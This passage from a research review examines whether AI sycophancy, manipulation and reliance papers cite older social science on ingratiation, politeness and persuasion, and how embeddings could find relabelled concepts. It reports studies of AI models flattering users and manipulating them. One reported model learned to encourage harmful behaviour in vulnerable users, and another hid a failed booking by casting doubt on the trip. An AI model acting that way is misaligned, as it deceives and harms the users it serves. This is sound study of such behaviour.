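Whether this paper counts as using research on flattery therefore depends on what that literature includes. Brown and Levinson's strategies for protecting positive face include exaggerating approval, seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement, which is close to what Jones called ingratiation, so the table records a conditional "use". If the target list included only studies with "flattery", "ingratiation" or "conformity" in their titles, the paper would count as citing none of the earlier research, like Malmqvist's survey. That would be a serious misclassification, since no other paper with a complete list in the table draws as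 much on older social science. A target list for a larger count should therefore include work on face and politeness.

Later papers can use the concept without citing its original source. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of advice on romantic relationships, explains positive and negative face in its background section, citing only a 2026 version of ELEPHANT. Seo and colleagues describe social sycophancy as preserving a user's desired self-image and cite the *Science* paper for it, but Goffman is not in their reference list. Such indirect use still counts as "absent", and it will probably become more common as more researchers adopt ELEPHANT. The benchmark is also changing. *Sweet Talkers* lists four dimensions where the 2025 preprint had five behaviours, so the code in the table applies only to the preprint.

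### Ingratiation research in BASIL

Atwell and colleagues take their account of sycophancy from research on ingratiation. Citing Burnstein, they list three common forms: excessive flattery, conforming to the other person's opinions, and changing how one presents oneself. They note that research on language models has mostly studied the second, which they call "opinion conformity", and they study it too.

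These three forms closely match the tactics that Jones set out in 1964, but the passages describing the forms credit Burnstein and do not name Jones.

The rest of the measure comes from elsewhere. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response may be reasoning well. They therefore ask the model for the probability of an outcome when it is given no opinion, when it is told that an unspecified person expects the outcome, and when it is told that the user expects it. Suppose the model answers 60%, 68% and 80% respectively. The 8-point rise in the second condition could be a response to the opinion as evidence. The researchers treat the further 12 points, which appear only when the opinion is the user's, as sycophancy.

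They also check whether the model's probabilities fit together, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(*X* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* | not *X*) (1 − *P*(*X*))]

Here *X* is the outcome and *E* is the evidence. If a model gives *X* a 50% chance, and gives *E* an 80% chance if *X* is true and a 40% chance otherwise, its probability for *X* after seeing *E* should be 0.40 / 0.60, or about 67%. If its estimate is 85% after the user predicts *X*, that is about 18 points too high by its own figures. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the researchers could use it for moral judgments and for forecasts of how a conversation would end.

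Bayes' rule and the studies of how people depart from it come from decision theory, economics and psychology, not from research on flattery. Without the citation to Burnstein, the paper would still have its formula and three conditions. It would lose its source for treating agreement as one of three forms of ingratiation, and with it the observation that sycophancy research has largely neglected the other two. The citation counts as "use" because the cited work shapes a definition, but this use is more limited than ELEPHANT's use of the concept of face.

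Comparing the user with another person still suits the concept well, since ingratiation is directed at someone in particular. But the comparison probably underestimates sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues expect that a model may take the unspecified person's opinion as a hint of what the user thinks. The other-person condition would then include some sycophancy, and subtracting that condition would remove it from the score.

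### Dates, authors and topics

Of the four papers that don't cite earlier research, two are from 2023, one is from 2024 and one is from October 2026. The two that do cite it are from 2025. Six papers are too few to tell whether citations of older work have increased, decreased or stayed the same.

The difference between author teams looks clearer. Wei and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind, and Seo and colleagues are computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Cheng, Lee and colleagues come from the computer science and psychology departments at Stanford and the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon. Their *Science* study draws on research about people throughout. They cite earlier evidence that people like having their views confirmed, which led them to ask whether users would prefer and trust a sycophantic model. They also varied whether the responses sounded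 human or machine-like, because other work suggests that humanlike AI affects people's judgments differently.

Their results depended on measuring both people and models. In the preprint's two experiments, for example, sycophantic responses reduced participants' willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in imagined conflicts and 10% in conflicts from their own lives.

The *Science* paper shares five of its six authors with the ELEPHANT paper, so the two are closer to one example of an interdisciplinary team than to two. Both also concern personal advice, which naturally raises questions about self-image and relationships. Wei and colleagues tested arithmetic and opinion questions, and Seo and colleagues tested trivia and science questions. A team that includes psychologists may cite more psychology because of what its members know, or because such teams choose topics that call for it.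 Separating these explanations would require comparing papers on the same topic by different kinds of teams.

### Is the research siloed?

The five complete reference lists mostly support Du and colleagues' complaint, in *Alignment Without Understanding*, that research on AI sycophancy is "siloed". Four contain nothing from the five groups, and the fifth contains work on face but no research on ingratiation. The papers do cite one another: the other four all cite Wei and colleagues, and all three that came out after Sharma and colleagues' paper cite it. Researchers normally cite close predecessors, and a line of research is siloed only if they seldom cite work outside it.

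ELEPHANT and BASIL cite earlier social science, so the complaint about missing citations is more accurate about flattery research than about social science in general. ELEPHANT takes its theory of social interaction from well outside computer science, but that theory is about politeness instead of ingratiation. The two theories describe much of the same behaviour. Ingratiation research would most clearly have added the flatterer's purpose, since Jones's account is about people who want something from the person they flatter, while people can protect each other's face out of ordinary courtesy.

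In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and argue that current research does not evaluate how people perceive it, although sycophancy is "inherently human-centric". They trace the word to a Greek term that combines "fig" and "show", and for its meaning they cite a work from 1917, well before psychology's work on ingratiation. They also note that the historical idea assumes a human being who is insincere for personal gain.

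The papers examined here largely confirm them. Wei and colleagues and Seo and colleagues scored only the models' answers. Cheng, Yu and colleagues had three annotators label 750 examples, but they knew the project and were checking an automatic scorer, not reacting to advice about their own lives. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers to choose between truthful and sycophantic responses to misconceptions, but the workers did not hold those misconceptions themselves. The *Science* study comes closest, since its participants discussed their own conflicts and rated the model's responses, but the preprint reports ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return, not whether participants noticed that the model was flattering them. A later questionnaire, the Social Sycophancy Scale, addresses that directly.

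The two complaints are connected, because a paper that scores only a model's answers has less reason to cite research on how people react to flattery. This is also the best defence of the papers that cite no earlier research. If a model becomes sycophantic because its training rewards agreement, researchers can study the reward, the data and the resulting behaviour without knowing why a junior employee flatters a manager. The defence works well for Wei and colleagues, because the success of their training method doesn't depend on what people think of flattery.

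The argument for leaving out earlier research is weaker for Sharma and colleagues, because their explanation of sycophancy depends partly on human preferences. They did not need older research to establish that raters tend to prefer agreement, since they measured this in 15,000 pairs of responses. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. But research on flattery could have suggested further comparisons, such as testing whether raters who shared the false belief in their misconceptions experiment would choose the sycophantic response more often than independent raters did.

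The ELEPHANT paper shows how earlier research can contribute to a study of training. Cheng, Yu and colleagues applied their measures to 1,404 requests for personal advice in data sets of human preferences. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language than rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in accepting the user's framing or suggesting indirect action. A researcher who looked only for agreement with stated beliefs would have missed this, because many requests for advice state no belief that can be checked.

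A result from Seo and colleagues also supports the defence. They tested a rough equivalent of the power that Jones's flatterers respond to by adding the sentence "I will be evaluating your response" to a user's opinion. The models' accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points from when the user said instead that they always trusted AI expertise. If models flattered for the reasons Jones gave, one might expect the prospect of evaluation to make them noticeably more agreeable. The test covered only short factual questions and models with public weights, and a single sentence may be too weak to represent real power over someone. Still, the result is direct, if modest, evidence that theories of why people flatter may not apply to language models.

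## What papers on manipulation and reliance cite

The word "sycophancy" entered AI safety through a blog post, and four of the five complete reference lists from papers on that topic contain nothing from the earlier literatures. Designers and human factors researchers, however, used "dark patterns" and "overreliance" before safety researchers did. If authors who borrow a term also look up where it came from, safety papers on manipulation and reliance should cite more of the older work than sycophancy papers do.

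To check this, the same reader applied the three codes to a second small set of papers, again picked by hand. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what it would mean for a system to manipulate people without its designers intending it. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) survey cases in which AI systems have misled people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. The two papers on reliance are the position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

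| Paper | Flattery and conformity | Survey response bias | Computers as social actors | Automation bias and trust | Persuasive technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Passing mention | Absent | Passing mention | Use |
| Park and colleagues, 2023 | Passing mention | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
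| Kran and colleagues, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Passing mention | Absent | Use |
| *Measuring and mitigating overreliance*, 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Cited | Not coded |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity*, 2026 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Cited | Not coded |

The reader again marked a group of older work "absent" only after checking a paper's whole reference list, which the reader did for three of the papers. "Cited" means that the list includes an older work from that group. The reader did not judge whether the paper uses that work.

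None of the three complete reference lists contains research on flattery or conformity. Two contain research on persuasive technology, which shapes both papers. The sycophancy papers with complete reference lists cite none of that research.

### Borrowed terms with and without their sources

The authors borrowed several terms from older research, and the reader checked whether they cited earlier work for each one.

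| Term | Paper | Earlier work cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | Kran and colleagues | Brignull and Darlo (2010); Gray and colleagues (2018); others |
| Ingratiation | Kran and colleagues | None |
| Captology, Fogg's name for the study of persuasive computers | Carroll and colleagues | Fogg (1998) |
| Acquiescence bias | Carroll and colleagues | Smith (1967); Müller and colleagues (2014) |
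| Nudging | Carroll and colleagues | Thaler and Sunstein (2009 edition) |
| Nudging | Williams and colleagues | None |
| Motivated reasoning | Williams and colleagues | Kunda (1990) |

"Dark patterns" is the clearest case of researchers borrowing a term and also citing the earlier research on it. Kran and colleagues cite about 65 works. Seven are from before 2021 and fall in the five groups, and five of those seven are about dark patterns. The older research also affected what they measured. They compared their categories with sixteen patterns that they credit to Harry Brignull, who coined the term, and explained which ones a chatbot could show. By the reader's count, their categories cover four of these patterns and partly cover three. The other nine, such as hidden costs and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, mostly depend on an app's screens or billing and rarely arise in conversation.

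DarkBench has six categories: promoting the developer's own brand, fostering friendship to keep the user coming back, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a user's text when asked to rephrase it. The researchers wrote 660 prompts with help from language models and tried them on 14 models. On average, the models showed the behaviour under test in 48% of conversations.

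Kran and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colin Gray and colleagues for the term "sneaking", but use it in a different sense. Gray and colleagues used the word for interfaces that hide, disguise or delay information that matters to the user, such as a charge that appears only at checkout. In the benchmark, a chatbot "sneaks" if it changes the meaning of a text it was asked to correct or summarise. One prompt asks for a grammatical version of the claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete. A model that softens the claim is marked as sneaking, though nobody gains from the change and the user can see it by comparing the two sentences. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%. It was also among the hardest to judge. The three language models that scored the answers agreed only moderately with human annotators on it, with kappas from 0.42 to 0.56.

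Kran and colleagues clearly worked with Brignull's taxonomy, but there is a smaller doubt about whether their bibliography entry identifies the version they read. The entry ends with a note that someone visited the website in September or February 2019 and the words "cited on p. 23", which look like leftovers from another author's bibliography. Several of the sixteen patterns also have names from Gray's 2018 study, so the list in its present form cannot date from 2010.

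Kran and colleagues ask whether a chatbot ingratiates itself with the user, and their scoring instructions mention "social ingratiation", but they cite no social psychology on the subject. Jones grouped compliments with agreement, whereas their benchmark counts friendliness as user retention and agreement as sycophancy. The rates were 77% for user retention and 13% for sycophancy. This gap doesn't show that Jones was wrong to group them, because the prompts differ too. In the user retention prompts, the user asks the chatbot for friendship or comfort. In many of the sycophancy prompts, the user invites it to endorse a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience, which safety training discourages. Someone working from Jones's account might have tested praise and agreement on the same ordinary topics.

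One likely reason for the difference is that "dark patterns" has a known inventor and looks like a technical term, so readers expect a citation. "Ingratiation" and "nudging" are also ordinary English words, so researchers can use them without realising, or without meaning to suggest, that each names a field of study.

### One author, two reference lists

Authors who use an older field's terms may be the ones who have already read its research. Comparing terms within one paper partly avoids this problem because the authors are the same.

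Williams and colleagues trained a language model to win approval from simulated users, much like a thumbs-up in a chatbot. In conversations that resembled therapy, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

The reference list of Williams and colleagues contains nothing from the five groups, but it does include two well-known psychology articles, Ziva Kunda's on motivated reasoning (1990) and Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's on people's explanations of their own behaviour (1977). These are the only references from before 2016. Williams and colleagues cite them because the models, when asked to reason before answering, produced elaborate justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. They named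 this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward), after the human tendency that Kunda described. If motivated reasoning were on the target list, the code would be "use".

They also write about "nudging" but cite no earlier work on it. In one of their settings, a chatbot fails to book a ticket and then casts doubt on the trip so that the user won't notice the failure. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word in *Nudge* for arrangements that steer people's choices while leaving every option open, such as making organ donation the default. The booking example fits the everyday meaning of the word well enough, so the missing citation is easy to defend.

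The gap can't be due to ignorance of this research. Micah Carroll is a joint first author of both this 2024 paper and the 2023 paper on defining manipulation, which cites Thaler and Sunstein, Fogg and Gray, so he knew the research by 2024. He also did most of the writing for the 2024 paper, according to its statement of contributions. In the formula *k* × *d*, the 2024 paper counts towards *k* but not *d*.

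The 2023 paper compares definitions, so it has to cite the people who proposed them. The 2024 paper instead reports a training experiment and cites the 2023 paper for its theory. That reference leads to Fogg, but the 2024 paper is still coded "absent".

Carroll and colleagues sort studies of manipulation by whether the AI system is deployed or simulated and whether the people are real or simulated. Williams and colleagues' experiment simulates both. A study without real participants has less need for a questionnaire or a theory of how people react, which may help explain that paper's reference list.

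Simulated users still reflect assumptions about people. To create vulnerable users, Williams and colleagues had a language model describe people who were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Research on who responds to flattery or persuasion could have made these descriptions more realistic. Their finding that a model can single out a small group probably doesn't depend on how realistic the descriptions were, because it held when they changed them. But how often this would happen with real users depends on how many of them reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, and they acknowledge that they ran no experiments with real users.

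### Where a definition of manipulation comes from

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation rely on and ask how a researcher could measure each one in an AI system. They do not settle on a single definition.

An *incentive* exists when influencing a person would increase the reward that the system receives in training. To find incentives, they recommend drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, what those decisions affect, and the reward. Suppose a recommender system chooses posts, the posts change a user's tastes, and the new tastes lead to more clicks. If clicks determine the reward, the diagram has a path from the decision through the user's tastes to the reward, so the system has an incentive to change those tastes. It may still not change them, for example because it had too little training.

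*Intent* separates a pattern of behaviour from an accident. Since nobody can be sure what a machine intends, the test is whether it acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. Judging *harm* requires comparing a person's situation with what it would have been without the system's action, which is difficult because people's views and tastes change anyway.

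Much of the cited work comes from philosophy and law. The most important source is Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 2019 defined manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Carroll and colleagues take from them the idea that covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. When people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

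If manipulation is covert, as the cited definition has it, an experiment has to find out what people noticed. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for caution about simply asking them. People can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes, a point for which they cite survey research on acquiescence. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well people understand the system, since someone who understands it is harder to influence covertly.

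The reader coded the survey research as a passing mention because the first reason alone would support the suggestion, but another reader could reasonably code it as use. One of the two works cited, from 1967, is also only loosely relevant, since its title refers to social desirability, a different bias from acquiescence.

The paper makes more use of research on persuasive technology. Carroll and colleagues give Fogg's 2003 definition of persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion. They then give a 2018 revision by Timotheus Kampik and colleagues, which covers any information system that proactively affects people's behaviour, whether or not this serves their interests. Kampik and colleagues had also observed that manipulation and related practices tend to occur together. The code is "use" because Carroll and colleagues apply this observation when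 they list the difficulties of running an experiment. A researcher who sees behaviour change must work out whether manipulation, persuasion or coercion caused it.

Fogg's 1998 framework covers only influence that someone intends, so it would exclude a recommender system that learned by itself to change users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues study that case, so they could not have used Fogg's framework unchanged.

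Of the paper's 183 references, about nine, or 5%, are to earlier work in the five groups, but this count depends heavily on the target list. The nine do not include Susser and colleagues, although no other source does more to shape the paper's account of covertness. A count limited to psychology, HCI, human factors and media research would therefore miss the older scholarship the paper draws on most. A count by field labels could wrongly include some sources. For the idea that manipulators benefit from what they do, the paper cites the American Psychological Association's dictionary and a self-help book about regaining control of one's life, and a program might class both as psychology.

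### Trust, deference and overreliance

Both papers on reliance cite older research on trust in machines. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 *Human Factors* review of trust in automation and a 1997 study by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer on how people take advice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites the 1999 experiment on automation bias. The advice study is about advice from people and falls outside the five groups, but it is relevant because researchers often measure reliance on a chatbot by checking how far people move from their own answer towards the chatbot's.

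These two papers fit the idea that using terms from earlier research leads authors to cite that research. In the other papers, however, related terms mostly lead to newer work. Carroll and colleagues mention "trust calibration", which means matching one's trust to how reliable a system is, and cite a 2020 experiment on AI-assisted decisions. When Kran and colleagues warn that humanlike chatbots encourage "over-trust", they cite a 2023 paper. They also cite a 2016 experiment on humanlike agents and trust, but only alongside a 2024 study that supports the same point, so the reader coded it as a passing mention. Authors may cite whatever a search for a borrowed term returns first, which for trust in AI is probably a recent study.

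Park and colleagues suggest that people may come to defer to sycophantic systems, challenge them less and gradually hand over decisions. They call this effect "enfeeblement" and don't use the word "overreliance". For support, they cite two works of psychology from the 1990s, one of which is Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of research on ingratiation. No other paper in the set is known to cite research on flattery.

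Park and colleagues cite Gordon's review only in passing, in half a sentence late in the paper, and their argument would be the same without it. Gordon examined how ingratiation affects people's judgments of the person doing it, whereas Park and colleagues need evidence that people accept a flatterer's advice. The two effects may go together, but evidence of the first does not establish the second. An earlier section of the paper describes human sycophants as people who use flattery and avoid disagreement to win the approval of the powerful. It cites no psychology for that description, though Gordon's review would have been relevant there.

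### Experiments on people that cite recent experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments in which people talked with persuasive AI systems or read their messages. The studies it names there all date from 2024 to 2026. One found that tailoring a message to its reader had a significant persuasive benefit, while another found only small effects. Psychologists were testing this kind of tailoring before language models could write such messages. Carroll and colleagues, for example, cite a 2012 experiment that matched persuasive appeals to people's personality traits.

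*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments, four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length.

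In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether giving people more arguments persuades them more. When an issue had little effect on them, people agreed more with a longer list of arguments, even weak ones, but when it affected them personally, adding weak arguments made them agree less. Their experiment suggests examining the AI advantage more closely by checking whether more information still helps when it is poor and the listener cares about the topic. A larger count should also add research on persuasion between people as a sixth group, since "persuasive technology" does not cover it.

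### Authors who work in both fields

No published review appears to have measured how often HCI and alignment papers cite each other. The best-known attempt to bring the two fields together is *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a 2024 review by Hua Shen and colleagues. It covers more than 400 papers published between 2019 and January 2024 in HCI, language processing and machine learning. "Bidirectional" refers to adapting AI systems to people and helping people adapt to AI systems. The review groups the papers by topic, which shows that the fields share many interests, but it does not record which papers in each field cite the other.

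Even that count would be hard to interpret, because many people belong to both fields. Researchers trained in HCI write safety papers, and some publish the same line of work at HCI and machine learning conferences. When a safety paper on overreliance cites *Human Factors*, readers can't tell from the reference list whether a safety researcher looked beyond the field or a human factors researcher cited familiar work in a paper for a new audience.

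Including or excluding papers that have an author trained in HCI or psychology can greatly change the result. Suppose a sample has 40 safety papers, and ten have such an author. Eight of those ten use earlier research, as do three of the other 30. The share of papers that use earlier research is then 27.5% if the ten are included and 10% if they are excluded.

| Which papers the researcher counts | Papers that use earlier research | Share |
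|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 11 | 27.5% |
| Only those without an author trained in HCI or psychology | 3 | 10% |
| Only those with such an author | 8 | 80% |

More than a quarter of safety researchers use older work if the ten papers count as safety research, but they rarely do if those papers count as HCI. The overall share could also rise without anyone changing their citation habits. It would be 45% if half the papers had an author trained in HCI or psychology and the rates within each group stayed the same.

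The researcher should therefore decide what counts as a safety paper before looking at its authors, record their training or earlier publications separately, and report both groups. An author's department is only a rough guide to their training, since an HCI researcher may work in a computer science department or at an AI company.

Micah Carroll's two papers show that researchers' training doesn't fully explain what they cite either. Comparing several papers by the same authors would help separate what they know from what a particular kind of paper leads them to cite. This would work best for people who have written both experiments on models and studies of users, because their reading changes less from one paper to the next than what the paper requires.

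## Finding the same idea under a different name

Checking reference lists against a target list of older research only works if the person who compiled the target list recognised which research covers the same topic. That is hard when two fields use different words for it. A search for "sycophancy", for example, will not find Jones's *Ingratiation*. Psychologists have had the same problem within their own field and have named two of the mistakes it causes.

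### Jingle and jangle

In 1904, Edward Thorndike described the *jingle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, added the *jangle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are different because their names differ. According to Wikipedia, Kelley's example was that people treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as separate qualities although measurements of the two largely overlapped.

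Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality research. Two questionnaires can both be labeled as measures of "orderliness" when one asks whether people do unexpected things and the other asks whether they can never find anything. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" sound like different traits, but a statement such as "I finish whatever I begin" could measure either. The problem may be widespread, since a database of psychological tests contains more than 38,000 named constructs (the qualities that tests are meant to measure), and researchers rarely use most of them.

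Relabeling gives one thing two names, as Kelley described. It becomes a fallacy only if someone concludes that the names refer to different things. ELEPHANT introduced the term "social sycophancy" but traced it to Goffman's work on face, so its readers can find the older research. When a paper doesn't trace its terms this way, the researchers may not know the older work. The psychologist Jack Block wrote in 1995 that researchers sometimes invent redundant constructs because they lack historical knowledge, as quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020). Researchers in different traditions can also keep separate vocabularies out of habit.

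### Searching by similarity of text

A program can look for relabeling by comparing what texts say instead of which terms they use. It first turns each abstract or questionnaire item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model produces these numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is *cosine similarity*:

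cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The researcher then compares every safety abstract with every older one and keeps the closest pairs. Seventy sycophancy papers and 10,000 older psychology papers make 700,000 pairs, and the closest 0.1% is 700 pairs. Next, the researcher removes pairs in which the newer paper cites the older one, because those authors have acknowledged the connection. Finally, experts from both fields read the remaining pairs and judge whether the two papers in each pair describe the same phenomenon.

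Before removing the pairs linked by citation, the researcher can use them to test the method. BASIL, for example, takes its account of ingratiation from Burnstein, so the program should rank that pair highly. If it doesn't, it will probably also miss similar pairs that aren't linked by citation.

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) used embeddings to search for both fallacies in a public collection of personality questionnaires. The collection has 4,452 items, grouped into 459 scales (sets of items that together measure one construct) with 277 different labels. Wulff and Mata adapted a small language model by training it on 200,000 pairs of personality items. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's items and embedded the labels separately, so they could compare the content of two scales' items with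 the meaning of their labels.

They had to decide how similar two scales must be to count as the same. They reasoned that the collection contains at least five distinct constructs and at most 100. With five constructs of equal size, about one pair in five would measure the same thing, so they classed the least similar 80% of pairs as different. With 100 constructs, about one pair in 100 would match, so they classed the most similar 1% as the same. They left the pairs in between undecided. Applying the same rule to the labels gave these thresholds:

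| | Different if similarity is below | Same if similarity is above |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the scales | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Labels | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Wulff and Mata found 340 pairs of scales with similar labels but different content (possible jingle fallacies) and 164 with different labels but similar content (possible jangle fallacies). That makes 504 in total, though a later passage in their article says 540. Either figure is about 0.5% of the 105,111 possible pairs among 459 scales. They call their thresholds arbitrary but principled. Other thresholds changed the number of candidates, but the proportions of the two kinds stayed similar.

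The method found some convincing cases. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale shared seven items. Two scales labelled "orderliness" had a similarity of only 0.3, because one was mostly about cleanliness and the other about tradition.

Wulff and Mata also tried grouping the scales by content and giving each group a new label. One grouping used 68 labels instead of 277 and reduced the number of candidates to 228. But 215 of those were jingle fallacies, because with fewer labels, more scales with different content share one. Merging "sycophancy" with "ingratiation" would carry the same risk.

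### When the wording misleads

This success may not carry over to a search across fields. The pairs of scales that Wulff and Mata flagged as possible jangle fallacies shared an average of 3.8 items out of a possible 9.7 or so, and only seven of the 164 pairs shared none. Papers from AI safety and social psychology seldom share whole sentences, so finding the same idea under different names in them is more like finding those seven pairs.

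The rule for labels can also miss relabeled research, because it flags a jangle fallacy only when the two names have different meanings. "Sycophancy" and "ingratiation" are close in ordinary English, so an embedding model would probably give them a similarity above 0.25. The rule would then exclude the pair, however similar the research was. A search for relabeling across fields should therefore compare descriptions of the research and ignore the names.

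Similar wording doesn't guarantee a match either. When Wulff and Mata compared their model's predictions with people's answers, they ignored whether two items rose together or moved in opposite directions, so an item about agreeing with everyone and one about contradicting everyone could count as closely related. For scales whose answers the model had not seen in training, its predictions correlated at 0.63 with the relationships in people's answers, which accounts for about 40% of the variation. Wulff and Mata also note in their review that texts about related subjects can describe different things. For example, papers on feeling stressed and papers on raised levels of the hormone cortisol will both mention stress.

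The opposite error is harder to notice, because experts never see a pair that the program has ranked too low. A safety abstract may describe reward models and multi-turn benchmarks, while an older abstract on the same behaviour describes supervisors and promotions. *What are we really measuring?* makes a related point about questionnaires, where two sets of items can appear to measure different things merely because they use different words, even if the same psychological process underlies the answers.

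In *Finding Cultural Holes* (2014), Vilhena, Foster and colleagues developed a way to measure how far apart two fields' vocabularies are. They grouped papers from the digital library JSTOR into fields by their citations, counted how often each field used particular phrases in the full texts, and calculated how efficiently a writer from one field could communicate with a reader from another.

*Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019), which applies the measure to single words in abstracts, explains it in terms of codes. An efficient code gives short codewords to common terms and long ones to rare terms. If the writer and reader belong to different fields, the reader's code will not suit the writer's vocabulary, and messages will take more bits. The measure divides the bits needed with the writer's own code by the bits needed with the reader's:

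efficiency = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / −Σ *p* log₂ *q*

Here *p* is how often the writer's field uses a term and *q* is how often the reader's field does. The table shows two invented fields that use only four terms.

| Term | Share in the writer's field | Share in the reader's field |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Praise | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ingratiation | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Conformity | 1/8 | 1/8 |

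The writer's own code averages 1.75 bits per term and the reader's code averages 2.5, so the efficiency is 0.70. Two fields with identical vocabularies would score 1. If the reader's field never uses a term, the formula gives that term an infinite code length, so the researcher has to assign such terms a small frequency. This would matter for "sycophancy", which psychologists have rarely used.

A low score is a sign that a text search between two fields is likely to miss matches. It doesn't show that the fields use different names for the same idea, since fields that study unrelated subjects also use different words.

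### Comparing sycophancy with three older concepts

Experts who judge a close pair of concepts need to compare more than the wording. The table compares sycophancy in language models with ingratiation, opinion conformity (an ingratiation tactic) and acquiescence in surveys.

| | Sycophancy in language models | Ingratiation | Opinion conformity | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A language model | A person who depends on someone else | The same | A survey respondent |
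| What the actor gains | Nothing it is known to want, though training may have rewarded approval | The other person's liking, and benefits that may follow | The same | Perhaps less effort, or avoiding disagreement |
| Behaviour measured | Agreement, praise, validation, or giving up a correct answer | Compliments, agreement, favours and self-presentation | Moving a stated opinion towards the other person's | Answering "agree" or "true" regardless of content |
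| Comparison standard | A correct answer, the model's answer without the user's opinion, or human answers | How the person behaves with nothing to gain | The opinion the person gives in private or beforehand | The answer to the same question with its meaning reversed |

Opinion conformity is the closest match to sycophancy in both behaviour and method. Wei and colleagues asked models about wrong sums with and without a user endorsing them, and a psychologist could similarly compare what people say in private with what they tell their supervisor. A safety paper that studies only this behaviour has, to that extent, given opinion conformity a new name.

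Jones's flatterers differ most clearly from sycophantic language models in what they gain, since they want something from the person they flatter. A language model may have learned to agree because raters preferred agreement, but it normally receives no reward from the user it is talking to. Cotra's original use of "sycophant" was closer to Jones's idea of a flatterer, since her hypothetical model pursued human approval.

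Acquiescence fits this difference better because it requires no goal, but it differs from sycophancy. A respondent who acquiesces will agree with both a statement and its opposite, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with whichever one the user holds. Both tendencies can contribute to the same answer. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of a set of statements and with 60% of their opposites when no user gives an opinion. A consistent model's two figures would add up to 100%, so the extra 20 points, 10 for each set, indicate acquiescence. If agreement with the original statements rises to 85% when a user endorses them, the 25-point increase is a response to the user. Wei and colleagues' smallest model, which accepted every wrong sum after training, looks more like acquiescence.

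Whether earlier research covers the same idea also depends on how a paper defines sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions. The user must express or imply a belief, preference or self-image; the model must move towards it; and the response must become less sound as a result, for example by omitting a needed correction. The third condition excludes deserved praise and ordinary sympathy. Research on ingratiation does not require this, since an accurate compliment can still serve the flatterer's purpose. The first condition is another difference, because human flatterers often give uninvited compliments.

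### One name for several behaviours

Ye and colleagues found that sycophancy covers several behaviours, which the comparison above groups together. They classified the behaviours in their 70 papers by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. An implicit response might leave out an unwelcome fact instead of endorsing a false claim. A paper could appear in more than one category. The last column of the table adds the closest older research.

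| What the model responds to | Explicit | Implicit | Closest older research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that one can check | 44 papers | 11 papers | Asch's conformity experiments |
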